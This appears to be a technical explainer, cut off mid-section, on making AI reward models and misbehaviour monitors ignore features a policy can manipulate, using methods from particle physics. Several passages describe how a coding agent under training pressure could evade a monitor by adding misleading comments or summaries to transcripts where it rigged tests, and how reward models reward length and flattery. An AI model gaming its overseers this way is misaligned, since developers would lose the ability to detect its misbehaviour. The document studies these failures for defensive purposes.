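# Training monitors and reward models to ignore features a policy can manipulate

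## Why oversight classifiers lean on features a policy can change

People read only a small part of what large language models write, so other models do most of the judging. During training, a reward model scores each of the language model's answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the language model is in use, a monitor checks its outputs and flags any that look like misbehaviour. The term *oversight classifier* covers both reward models and monitors.

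Oversight classifiers tend to base part of their score on properties such as length, list formatting or a confident tone, which the overseen model can change without behaving any better. One remedy is *decorrelation*, which means training or correcting the classifier so that its score is statistically independent of a chosen property. Particle physicists developed many of the methods because they needed classifiers that pick out rare collisions without learning the mass of the particle involved.

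### Policies, reward models and monitors

In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, the *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the example of a thermostat, whose policy might be to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is a prompt, and the action is the whole answer. The thermostat's reward comes from the room temperature, but no instrument measures how good an answer is, so developers train a reward model on human judgements to score answers instead.

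That substitute is the *reward model*. People see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick the better one. The usual way to turn their picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which supposes that each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ turns this into

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

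so only differences between scores matter. A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ in place of a next word. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the trained reward model scores them, and the optimiser updates the policy to increase the score minus a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. A simpler way to use the reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an alternative to RLHF. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged,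 but quirks in the scores can still affect which answer the user sees.

A *monitor* has the narrower task of estimating whether an output or a series of actions contains misbehaviour. Developers typically train it on transcripts labelled good or bad. It takes as input either the text or the policy's internal activations, which are the numbers the policy computes while producing its output. In deployment, a score above some threshold blocks the action or sends it to a human reviewer. Developers can also use the monitor's score as a penalty in training, in which case the monitor functions as a reward model.

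How much pressure a classifier comes under depends on how it is used. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, researchers at the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023) subjectively rated a system's incentive to exploit its overseer as high when the overseer supplies the training signal and medium when it only audits. They add that even an audit creates some pressure, for instance when developers use its result to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings.

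### How a feature gets into the score

The Bradley–Terry loss does not distinguish features that caused a choice from features that merely correlate with it. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus $w$ to the score of any answer formatted as a list. When both answers are lists, or neither is, $w$ cancels out. In the remaining pairs, training raises $w$ when the list was chosen and lowers it when the other answer was. If the list was chosen in a fraction $q$ of these pairs and the score uses no other features, the best-fitting bonus is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

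Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such pairs in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, on which many open reward models train. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, a bonus of 0.64. For answers heavy in jargon, the share was 54.4% and the bonus would be 0.18. These preferences are modest, but trained models can rely on a feature much more than people do. The researchers also rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery, vagueness), kept the rest as constant as they could, and compared human choices with model choices. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

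Reward models rely on features a policy can change partly because they are built on language models that already represent those features. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the scoring layer sits on top of a language model whose internal representation encodes irrelevant properties alongside whatever makes an answer good. Information about style is therefore available to the scoring layer before training on preference pairs begins.

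Some features correlate with the label more strongly than others. The link is well established for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth et al., 2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones across preference datasets. It also cites a case in which a grader used a checklist, with no learned preferences. Items asking for something to be *present* carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. The link is less consistent for flattery. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common, datasets differ, and the largest margins often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. Confidence and stock phrases plausibly become correlated with the label in a similar way, since an annotator who cannot check a fact may mistake a confident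 answer for a correct one.

More data helps to a degree. Wang and colleagues trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from the forum network StackExchange, and the models became more neutral about style as they scaled. This lowered their scores on some tests whose judges themselves favored style.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected 1,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the shorter one, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. Five public reward models agreed with the human choice in only 20.3% to 50.7% of pairs, averaging 32.8%, where chance would give 50%. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that some newer models have the opposite bias and give longer answers lower scores.

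### A monitor that relies on comments

A monitor for a coding agent might be trained on 500 good transcripts and 500 bad ones. In the bad ones, the agent did something like rig a test instead of fixing the bug. Most of the good ones contain a comment explaining the change.

| | Comment | No comment |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 450 | 50 |
| Bad | 50 | 450 |

The rule "no comment means bad" classifies 900 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly. It catches 450 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 50 good ones, and a developer who tests it on fresh data from the same source will again see about 90% accuracy. If every transcript had a comment, the rule would flag nothing and miss every bad transcript. Its accuracy would still be 50%, but only because it would pass all the good transcripts.

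A real monitor would combine the comment with other evidence, which makes the failure less severe but doesn't eliminate it. Comments are nine times as common among good transcripts as among bad ones. If the rest of the evidence is independent of the comment within each class, a well-calibrated classifier divides the odds of "bad" by nine when it finds a comment and multiplies them by nine when it finds none. Suppose a transcript's code alone makes it five times as likely to be bad as good. The odds of "bad" are then 45 to 1 without a comment but 5 to 9 with one, so the transcript passes if it includes a comment.

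Human review does not reliably prevent this. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that comments did not help programmers judge model-written assertions about code more accurately. When a comment described the assertion incompletely, programmers were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with an exact comment. Comments could therefore influence the training data through such reviewers' labels.

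The comment is a *manipulable feature*, meaning a property of an output that the policy can change without changing what the classifier should judge. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) put this in causal terms in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label, while improvement changes both. In their example, an employer screens programmers by their open-source contributions. The screen encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages them to pad their contributions if skilled people just happen to contribute more.

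The harm from relying on a non-causal feature also depends on how hard the feature is to change by itself. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier uses only a non-causal feature and still brings about improvement, because changing the feature together with its cause is easier than changing the feature alone. Similarly, the comment rule would do little harm if the easiest way to produce a convincing comment were to write code that deserved it. But a language model can write a misleading comment in a few dozen words.

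### Shift that a policy causes

Ordinary distribution shift occurs when a classifier's inputs in use differ from its training data for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Suppose the agent moves to projects whose style guides discourage comments, and only 300 of 500 good transcripts now contain a comment, so false alarms rise from 50 to 200. This is a nuisance, but the developer can see it, collect new data and retrain.

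A policy can also start adding comments everywhere without a plan or any knowledge of the monitor. If low suspicion raises the policy's reward, training makes the commented version of a bad transcript more likely than the uncommented version, because the commented version scores better. The policy therefore shifts towards transcripts that the classifier wrongly clears, and nobody sees these missed cases. If the developer replaces the comment rule with another shortcut, the policy shifts towards whatever that shortcut favours.

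*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls predictions performative when they change the distribution of what they predict, as a traffic forecast changes traffic. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) separates this effect from outside drift by treating the data at any moment as a mixture. A share $1-\alpha$ comes from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that arises in response to the deployed model $\theta$, and the remaining share $\alpha$ comes from a distribution that changes for other reasons. A fixed test set, or *audit distribution*, can measure how the comment rule performs on old transcripts, but not how often a policy trained against the rule will write comments, which is a property of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the *policy-induced distribution*.

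Performative shift sometimes works against the classifier, and *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models that case. A player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs +1 for accept and −1 for reject. A player called Contestant may then change an input $x$ into $y$, and picks $y$ to maximise $f(y) - c(x,y)$, where $c$ is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input whenever some acceptable $y$ has a cost below 2. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success well until parents start buying books that nobody reads. Adding comments is easier than buying books, and in the transcript example all 450 uncommented bad transcripts would gain comments and be accepted.

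Retraining works less well here than it does for ordinary distribution shift. Lee and Zrnic prove that, for a well-behaved loss, repeated retraining keeps up when the data respond mildly enough to each change in the model and drift from other causes is slow. A policy that adds comments whenever they help at all does not respond mildly, because it writes them everywhere if the classifier gives them even a slight weight and has no reason to write them if the weight is zero.

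### Three meanings of "ignoring the comment"

*Marginal independence* requires the score to have the same distribution for transcripts with and without a comment, when good and bad transcripts are pooled. The comment rule fails as badly as possible, flagging none of the 500 commented transcripts and all 500 uncommented ones. A perfect monitor, which flags every bad transcript and no good ones, also fails because it flags 10% of the commented transcripts (50 of 500) and 90% of the uncommented ones (450 of 500). Since commented transcripts are more often good in these data, an informative score can meet this condition only by making mistakes.

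*Conditional independence* requires the same match separately within each true class. The perfect monitor passes because it flags all bad transcripts and no good ones, whether or not they have comments. The comment rule still fails because it flags all 450 bad transcripts without a comment and none of the 50 with one.

*Counterfactual invariance* requires that the score for a single transcript stay the same when the comment is added or deleted and everything else is left fixed. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been had the feature $Z$ taken the value $z$, and require $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. A monitor that judges only what the code does meets this requirement, but the comment rule fails it because adding or deleting the comment always reverses its verdict.

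This last condition, counterfactual invariance, is the one that matters against a policy, because it covers changes such as adding a comment to a bad transcript. It is also the hardest to check, because ordinary data contain only one version of each transcript. Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance implies marginal independence in some causal settings and conditional independence in others, but neither form of independence implies counterfactual invariance.

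Suppose a monitor looks for edited test files when a transcript has a comment and for odd network calls when it has none. Each check catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 10% of good ones, with or without comments, so the monitor's output is conditionally independent of the comment, given whether the transcript is bad. But if a bad transcript has odd network calls and no edited test files, the policy can evade the monitor by adding a comment. If the two signs occur independently in bad transcripts, a policy that always picks the version that passes will lower the catch rate from 80% to 64%, the share of bad transcripts that show both signs.

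### Why deleting the feature is not enough

Stripping out the comments before the monitor reads the transcript does not work well, because other parts of the transcript still reveal them. Veitch and colleagues describe how parts of the input that have no causal effect on the label act as proxies for the feature, which predicts the label. Length cannot be stripped out at all, because it is a property of the whole text.

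An agent that explains its code in comments probably also tends to end with a summary of its work. Suppose 95% of commented transcripts end with a summary and 5% of uncommented ones do, in both the good and bad classes. 430 of the 500 good transcripts then have a summary, as do 70 of the bad ones. A monitor trained with the comments deleted can still learn the rule "no summary means bad", which is right 86% of the time. Deleting the comments lowers the monitor's accuracy on the audit data by four percentage points, but a policy can defeat it just as thoroughly by ending every transcript with a summary.

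Deleting features that a policy can manipulate can also remove evidence. A comment that misdescribes the code beneath it may be a sign of a bad transcript, and a monitor without access to comments cannot detect the mismatch. This is a reason to leave the input intact and constrain the classifier's score instead, or the internal representation used to compute it.

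## Training a classifier against an adversary that guesses the feature

Particle physicists usually constrain the classifier's score rather than change its input, and they most often want the score to ignore mass. An unknown heavy particle at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would decay almost at once, so physicists measure the debris and calculate what mass the parent particle would have had. Over many collisions, these masses form a spectrum. Ordinary processes, called the *background*, produce a smooth, usually falling curve, and a new particle would add a bump at its own mass.

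Simulations of the background are not accurate enough to show whether a small bump is real, so physicists estimate the background from the data. *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (Benne, Hein and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. For each mass the particle might have, the analyst defines a *signal region* around that mass and fits a smooth curve to the *sidebands*, the mass ranges on either side that should contain almost no signal. The curve predicts how many background events belong in the signal region, and finding more events than that is evidence for a particle.

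### How a classifier creates a false bump

A rare particle would not stand out in the full data, so the analyst first runs a classifier and keeps only the events with high scores. Suppose the signal region and two equally wide sidebands each contain 10,000 background events, and there is no new particle. If the classifier passes 1% of the background at every mass, 100 events remain in each window and the sidebands predict the signal region correctly. If it passes 3% in the signal region and 1% elsewhere, 300 events remain in the signal region, but the sidebands predict 100. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the extra 200 events look like overwhelming evidence of a new particle. Physicists call this effect *mass sculpting*.

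Ordinary training encourages this because the simulated signal events all have masses near the hypothesised value, so a mass near that value is good evidence of signal. Leaving the mass out of the inputs may not be enough, as Kasieczka and Shih point out in *DisCo Fever* (2020). Deleting the comments was not enough for the same reason. Using only inputs that correlate weakly with mass helps. A recent search at the CMS experiment did this for some of its classifiers, according to *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026).

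The problem doesn't show up in the usual performance figures. *Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026) removed the mass constraint from an anomaly detector, and the detector's apparent sensitivity went up. But it now gave high scores to background events in particular mass ranges, which made the sideband estimate unreliable.

The sideband method works if background events pass at the same rate at every mass. This condition is conditional independence within one class, so the scores of signal events don't matter. Kasieczka and Shih note that independence guarantees a smooth background but is not necessary for one, so a pass rate that rose gently with mass would also work.

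### The pivot objective

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, turned the requirement into a training method. They write $X$ for the data, $Y$ for the true class and $Z$ for a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the experiment is trying to measure. A *pivot* is a quantity whose distribution is the same for every value of the nuisance parameter. A classifier's score $f(X)$ is a pivot if

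$$p(f(X)=s \mid z) = p(f(X)=s \mid z') \quad \text{for all } s, z, z'.$$

This is marginal independence. The conditional version adds $y$ to both sides, and a developer can impose it for one class only.

The method trains two networks. The classifier $f$ reads $x$ and outputs a score $s$, its estimate of the probability that $Y=1$. The *adversary* $r$ reads only $s$ and outputs a probability distribution over the values of $Z$. If $Z$ has a few possible values, $r$ is an ordinary classifier. If $Z$ is continuous, $r$ can output the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves. When the score contains no information about $Z$, $r$ can do no better than output the overall distribution of $Z$ for every score.

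Each network has a loss that measures how little probability it gave to the truth:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_f(Y \mid X)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_r(Z \mid f(X))].$$

Training looks for the solution of

$$\min_f \max_r \; \mathcal{L}_f - \lambda \mathcal{L}_r .$$

Maximising over $r$ means making $\mathcal{L}_r$ small, so $r$ learns to predict $Z$ as well as it can. Minimising over $f$ rewards accurate classification and scores from which $r$ predicts badly. The updates alternate:

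1. Freeze $f$. Draw a batch of examples, compute their scores, and take one gradient step that improves $r$'s predictions of $z$ from $s$. Do this $K$ times, with a new batch each time.
2. Freeze $r$. Draw another batch and take one gradient step on $f$ that lowers $\mathcal{L}_f - \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$. The gradient passes through $r$ on its way to $f$, so it carries information about which change to each score would most increase $r$'s error.
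3. Go back to step 1, because the scores have changed and $r$ is out of date.

After training, the developer keeps $f$ and discards $r$.

### Why the solution is a pivot

In the proof, the entropy $H(Z)$ is the lowest average loss achievable when predicting $Z$ with no information, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the lowest achievable when $S$ is known. Proposition 1 of Louppe and colleagues is that, when $\lambda = 1$ and both networks are flexible enough to represent any required function, $f$ is both an optimal classifier and a pivot if the minimax value equals $H(Y\mid X) - H(Z)$.

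Start with $f$ fixed. The adversary's loss is lowest when its output is the true distribution $p(z \mid s)$, and the loss is then $H(Z \mid f(X))$. Substituting this leaves an objective that depends on $f$ alone:

$$E'(f) = \mathcal{L}_f - H(Z \mid f(X)).$$

Both terms have limits. The classification loss cannot fall below $H(Y \mid X)$, and reaches it only when $f$ outputs the true probability of each class. Seeing the score cannot make $Z$ harder to predict, so $H(Z \mid f(X)) \le H(Z)$, with equality only when $Z$ and the score are independent. Together these give

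$$E'(f) \;\ge\; H(Y \mid X) - H(Z).$$

If either term does not reach its limit, $E'(f)$ is strictly greater than the bound. A classifier that reaches the bound must therefore be both optimal and independent of $Z$, as the proposition states.

The proposition does not guarantee that such a classifier exists. In the example of 1,000 coding transcripts, 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones have a comment. Half of all transcripts have one, so $H(Z) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. If a careful reading of the code settles whether a transcript is bad, then $H(Y\mid X) = 0$ and the bound is −0.693. A perfect monitor has zero classification loss, but anyone who sees its verdict can guess whether there was a comment and be right 90% of the time. $H(Z \mid f(X))$ is therefore about 0.325, and the perfect monitor reaches only −0.325. No monitor reaches the bound, because the optimal verdict is $Y$ itself,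 which correlates with $Z$.

Louppe and colleagues describe this as the case where the nuisance parameter shapes the decision boundary. The bound is then strict, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence. In the transcript data, the most accurate monitor with full marginal independence confidently flags 100 bad transcripts (50 with a comment, 50 without), confidently clears 100 good ones split the same way, and gives the other 800 a score of 0.5. Its classification loss is $0.8 \times 0.693 \approx 0.555$, so its objective is $0.555 - 0.693\lambda$, against $-0.325\lambda$ for the perfect monitor. Above $\lambda \approx 1.5$, the monitor that scores 80% of transcripts at 0.5 has the lower objective.

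Much of this conflict comes from giving the adversary good and bad transcripts together. If the adversary gets only good transcripts, it can't guess the feature from a perfect monitor's scores, because those scores are all the same.

### Results on simulated data

Louppe and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane. One class is centred on the origin and the other on $(1, 1+z)$, with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second class moves away from the first as $z$ grows, so an ordinary network's scores depend heavily on $z$. Adversarial training bent the decision boundary towards the vertical, which made the score depend less on the coordinate that $z$ shifts. The score distributions at $z = -1$, 0 and 1 became almost identical as a result.

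This lowered accuracy. A rule that uses only the horizontal coordinate is exactly pivotal and is right about 69% of the time, while a straight-line rule using both coordinates is right about 80% of the time at $z = 0$. In the experiment, the classification loss rose at first and later fell. The adversary's loss approached 1.419, the entropy of $z$, but the combined objective stayed above the bound.

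The collider experiment used *jets*, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. The task was to separate jets that come from a W boson, a possible sign of new physics, from ordinary *background* jets. The nuisance was *pileup*, other proton collisions that happen at the same moment and add unrelated energy to a jet. $Z$ had two values, no pileup and an average of 50 extra collisions. The adversary was trained only on background jets, because physicists use the search to test whether the data contain anything besides background.

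The yardstick was the approximate median significance, which estimates how many standard deviations separate the expected result from pure background. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano (2020), in *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*, give a formula that, without its regularising term, is

$$\sqrt{2\left[(N_s+N_b)\ln\left(1+\tfrac{N_s}{N_b}\right)-N_s\right]}$$

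for $N_s$ signal and $N_b$ background events. The test data represented 100 signal events and 1,000 background events, for which this formula gives 3.1 before any selection. Louppe and colleagues used a version that also allows for uncertainty in the background. Without an adversary, the significance peaked at about 7. At $\lambda = 10$ it peaked at about 7.8, and at $\lambda = 500$ the peak was lower again because independence had cost too much accuracy. These are averages over five runs on simulated jets, and the pileup in the test was of the kind the adversary had seen in training.

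Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017), in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, applied the method to jet mass. Their classifier had eleven inputs, including the mass itself. The adversary guessed from the classifier's score which of ten mass bins a background jet fell in, and $\lambda$ was set to 100. They calculated the significance each classifier could reach at its best threshold, given some uncertainty about the amount of background.

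When the background was known to within 5%, the adversarially trained network reached a significance of 5.05 standard deviations and the conventional network reached 4.97. With 50% uncertainty, they reached 3.67 and 2.82, and the conventional network's best threshold let every event through. The conventional network was better at separating signal from background, but using it to reject any events weakened the search because the selection reshaped the background and left no usable sidebands. Decorrelation helped most when the analyst knew little about the background from other sources.

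The independence was only approximate. The average score hardly varied with mass, but other dependence remained, and a threshold strict enough to reject half the signal still visibly distorted the background's mass spectrum. Shimmin and colleagues also trained a network against a related quantity, the logarithm of mass divided by transverse momentum. Its score became flat in that quantity but distorted the mass spectrum much more than the score of the network trained against mass itself. Similarly, a monitor made independent of the number of comments may still respond to their length.

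Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, note that such training reduces sensitivity to the nuisance but doesn't typically eliminate it, so analysts still have to account for what remains. Physicists also have to tune $\lambda$ separately because, as Dorigo and de Castro Manzano warn, the training procedure isn't guaranteed to balance the two losses in a way that suits the final analysis.

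### Gradient reversal, and what to make independent

A related method came from image recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a network trained on labelled images from one source to work on unlabelled images from another. They split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a label predictor, which classifies the image from that list. A third part, the domain classifier, uses the same list to predict which source the image came from.

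Between the feature extractor and the domain classifier they placed a *gradient reversal layer*. On the forward pass it leaves the numbers unchanged. On the backward pass, when training sends error signals back through the network, it multiplies them by $-\lambda$. With learning rate $\mu$, label loss $L_y$ and domain loss $L_d$, the three sets of parameters change as follows:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \quad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \quad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

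The domain classifier gets better at telling the sources apart while the feature extractor changes to make that harder. One backward pass updates all three parts, so standard software can train them together without an alternating loop. Ganin and Lempitsky raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is mostly noise early in training.

The method raised accuracy from 57% to 81% for a network trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits blended into colour photographs. Training on labelled blended digits gave 99%. The method failed to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

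Benne and colleagues used gradient reversal to reduce mass sculpting. Their extra network predicted either the mass of a sideband event or whether it came from the left or the right sideband. In an idealised set-up, adding one input that correlates strongly with mass increased their measure of sculpting more than tenfold. Gradient reversal with the left-or-right task brought the measure back close to the level expected from chance, with almost no loss of detection.

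Their hardest set-up compared events in the signal region with events in the sidebands, so the classifier could tell them apart using any input correlated with mass. The left-or-right task failed in this set-up at every weight they tried from 0.02 to 5. Predicting the mass itself removed the false peak in five of ten runs. In a simpler set-up, some runs could not detect the signal at all when $\lambda$ was too large. They chose $\lambda$ partly by checking detection on a simulated signal, which researchers searching for an unknown particle could not do in the same way.

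Gradient reversal as Ganin and Lempitsky used it makes an internal *representation* independent of the feature, whereas the pivot method makes only the final *score* independent. The score is computed only from the representation, so an independent representation guarantees an independent score. The reverse does not hold, because a monitor's representation could use one number to record whether there is a comment, and its last layer could ignore that number.

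Louppe and colleagues point out that their result requires only the score, not the classifier's internal representation, to be independent of the feature. This weaker condition should reduce accuracy less, and it is much easier to check, because a developer can compare histograms of the score for transcripts with and without comments. A representation has many dimensions, and a small adversary can miss information spread across them. Researchers have recovered features from representations after adversarial training had apparently removed them. Making the representation independent of the feature is still useful if someone later trains a new output layer on it, because the new layer could otherwise use the feature again.

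### Why the training is unstable

Ordinary training minimizes one loss, while adversarial training aims for a *saddle point*, which is a minimum for one network and a maximum for the other. As each network improves, it changes the problem the other is trained to solve.

A version with one parameter per network shows what can go wrong. Let $f$ have parameter $a$ and $r$ have parameter $b$, and let $f$ lower and $r$ raise

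$$E = \tfrac{c}{2}a^2 + ab - \tfrac{c}{2}b^2,$$

whose saddle point is $a = b = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\mu$ at once, the squared distance from the saddle changes by a factor of $(1-\mu c)^2 + \mu^2$. For $c = 0.1$, this is less than 1 only when $\mu$ is below about 0.2, and with larger steps the two parameters spiral outwards. Without the coupling term $ab$, each would converge at any step size below 20.

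*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analysed gradient reversal as a game between its three networks. It proved that gradient descent can lose its guarantee of converging to a local equilibrium unless the learning rate stays below a bound, and noted that training can also cycle. Replacing gradient descent with more accurate numerical solvers improved results by up to 3.5% in fewer than half the iterations.

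Kasieczka and Shih describe another failure, in which training can diverge to a meaningless result because the objective has no lower limit. While $r$ is frozen, $f$ can keep lowering $\mathcal{L}_f - \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$ by producing scores for which $r$ gives the correct answer a probability $p$ near zero, since $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The adversary also more than doubled the number of settings they had to tune. They matched its results without a second network by penalising distance correlation, a statistic that is zero only when two quantities are independent.

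Proposition 1 describes the solution but doesn't show that the algorithm finds it. Louppe and colleagues argue that $f$ should converge if $r$ reaches its optimum before every small step of $f$, but they state that convergence with a finite number $K$ of adversary steps remains unproven. In practice, researchers try to keep the adversary ahead of the classifier in training. Shimmin and colleagues updated their adversary 100 times before they began training the classifier, and set the adversary's learning rate a thousand times higher than the classifier's.

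A weak adversary can also make a classifier's score look independent of $Z$ when it is not. Any adversary's loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is at least $H(Z\mid f(X))$, so the score retains at least $H(Z) - \mathcal{L}_r$ of information about $Z$, and possibly much more. A better test is to freeze the finished classifier and train a new, stronger adversary on its scores.

### From particles to policies

For a monitor, $X$ is the transcript or the policy's internal activations, $Y$ is whether the policy misbehaved, and $Z$ is whether there is a comment. The monitor $f$ produces a suspicion score, and the adversary $r$ predicts from that score alone whether the transcript had a comment. Physicists train the adversary only on background because that is where false bumps come from. A developer who worries most about missed misbehaviour might train it only on bad transcripts, so that the monitor catches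 the same share of misbehaviour with and without a comment. In the example data, the adversary would then have only 50 bad transcripts with comments to learn from.

If the training works, the classifier gives the earlier transcript with suspicious code 5 to 1 odds of being bad whether or not it contains a comment, so adding one no longer clears the transcript.

Unlike a policy, a particle does not respond to the classifier. Jets arrive in the same proportions whichever classifier the analyst uses, so independence measured on a representative sample should hold for later collisions too. The sample may not be representative, however. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021) examines classifiers made insensitive to the difference between two simulations of the same process. In the cases it covers, a third simulation, not used in training, revealed that the difference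 between the first two greatly understated the true uncertainty. But that error comes from physicists' incomplete knowledge, and using the classifier does not make events more likely to fall where the simulations are wrong.

Optimising a policy against a monitor pushes its outputs towards such gaps. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that in most models, gaming changes the distribution of features given the label. The pivot condition depends on that distribution. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts whether or not they have a comment. Among those with a comment, three quarters have a short one, and the monitor catches 95% of these. The rest have a long, reassuring comment, and it catches 35%. An adversary that predicts only whether there is a comment has nothing to exploit, since the average catch rate is 80% in both groups. If training moves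 the policy to long, reassuring comments, the catch rate falls to 35%, but the monitor still passes the independence test on the original data.

The adversary $r$ is a poor stand-in for the policy because it predicts a feature from a score and never changes a transcript. The policy is more like Contestant in strategic classification, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) models as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other responds. A monitor can do badly in that game even if $r$ does no better than random guessing.

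Choosing $\lambda$ becomes harder for the same reason. Louppe and colleagues could compare $\lambda = 10$ with $\lambda = 500$ on one set of simulated collisions, because changing the classifier did not change the collisions. A developer would have to train a policy against the monitor at each value of $\lambda$ and measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. A developer who used only the audit data would set $\lambda$ to zero, because comments do predict good behaviour there.

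## Decorrelation without an adversary

Much of the difficulty of adversarial training comes from having to tune a second network and keep it ahead of the classifier. Several methods don't need a second network. Some reweight the training examples, some add a penalty calculated directly from the classifier's scores, and some leave the classifier unchanged and correct its output.

### Reweighting the training data

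The simplest method, *planing*, makes the feature useless for predicting the class. The developer draws a histogram of the feature for each class and gives every training example the weight

$$w = \frac{A_C}{n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples of the same class in the same bin and $A_C$ is a constant for class $C$. In the weighted data, the feature has the same flat distribution in both classes. The weights multiply each example's contribution to the training loss, and the developer drops them once training is over.

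In the 1,000 coding transcripts, the 50 bad ones with a comment and the 50 good ones without one each get a weight of 5, and the other 900 each get 0.56. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 transcripts, and the rule "no comment means bad" is right only half the time. The closing summary, which revealed which transcripts had comments even after the comments were deleted, also stops being useful because half of each weighted class has one. However, 100 transcripts now carry half the total weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 500 bad transcripts are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted ones.

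Planing makes the feature independent of the class, but the score can still depend on the feature. Suppose test files are edited in 30% of good transcripts with a comment, 10% of good transcripts without one, and 80% of bad transcripts either way. Among good transcripts, a monitor that flags edited test files has three times the false-alarm rate on those with a comment. Planing can't fix this because it gives every transcript in a group the same weight, which leaves the percentages within the group unchanged. Kasieczka and Shih note that planing does not guarantee independence, and Dorigo and de Castro Manzano warn that it works less well when other inputs reveal the feature. The closing summary was harmless only because it appeared with comments equally often in both classes.

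Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, tried planing on a network with eleven inputs that describe a jet's structure but not its mass. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random signal jet above a random background jet, fell from 0.872 to 0.778. Part of that drop is intended, since inferring the mass can raise a classifier's AUROC when it is calculated over all masses. At a threshold that kept half the signal, nearly three times as much background got through, but the selection distorted the background's mass spectrum far less. Another method reduced the AUROC only to 0.829. It rotates and rescales the inputs separately in each mass bin, so that background jets have the same variances and no linear correlations in every bin. Both methods performed about as well as adversarial training and a boosting method called uBoost, which took 10 to 100 times as long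 to train.

### Boosting for uniform efficiency

Stevens and Williams (2013), in *uBoost*, built the constraint into boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts events with a series of yes-or-no questions. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence and gives more weight to the events that earlier trees got wrong. uBoost multiplies the weight of each signal event $i$ by a second factor,

$$u_i = \exp\big(\beta(\bar\varepsilon - \varepsilon_i)\big),$$

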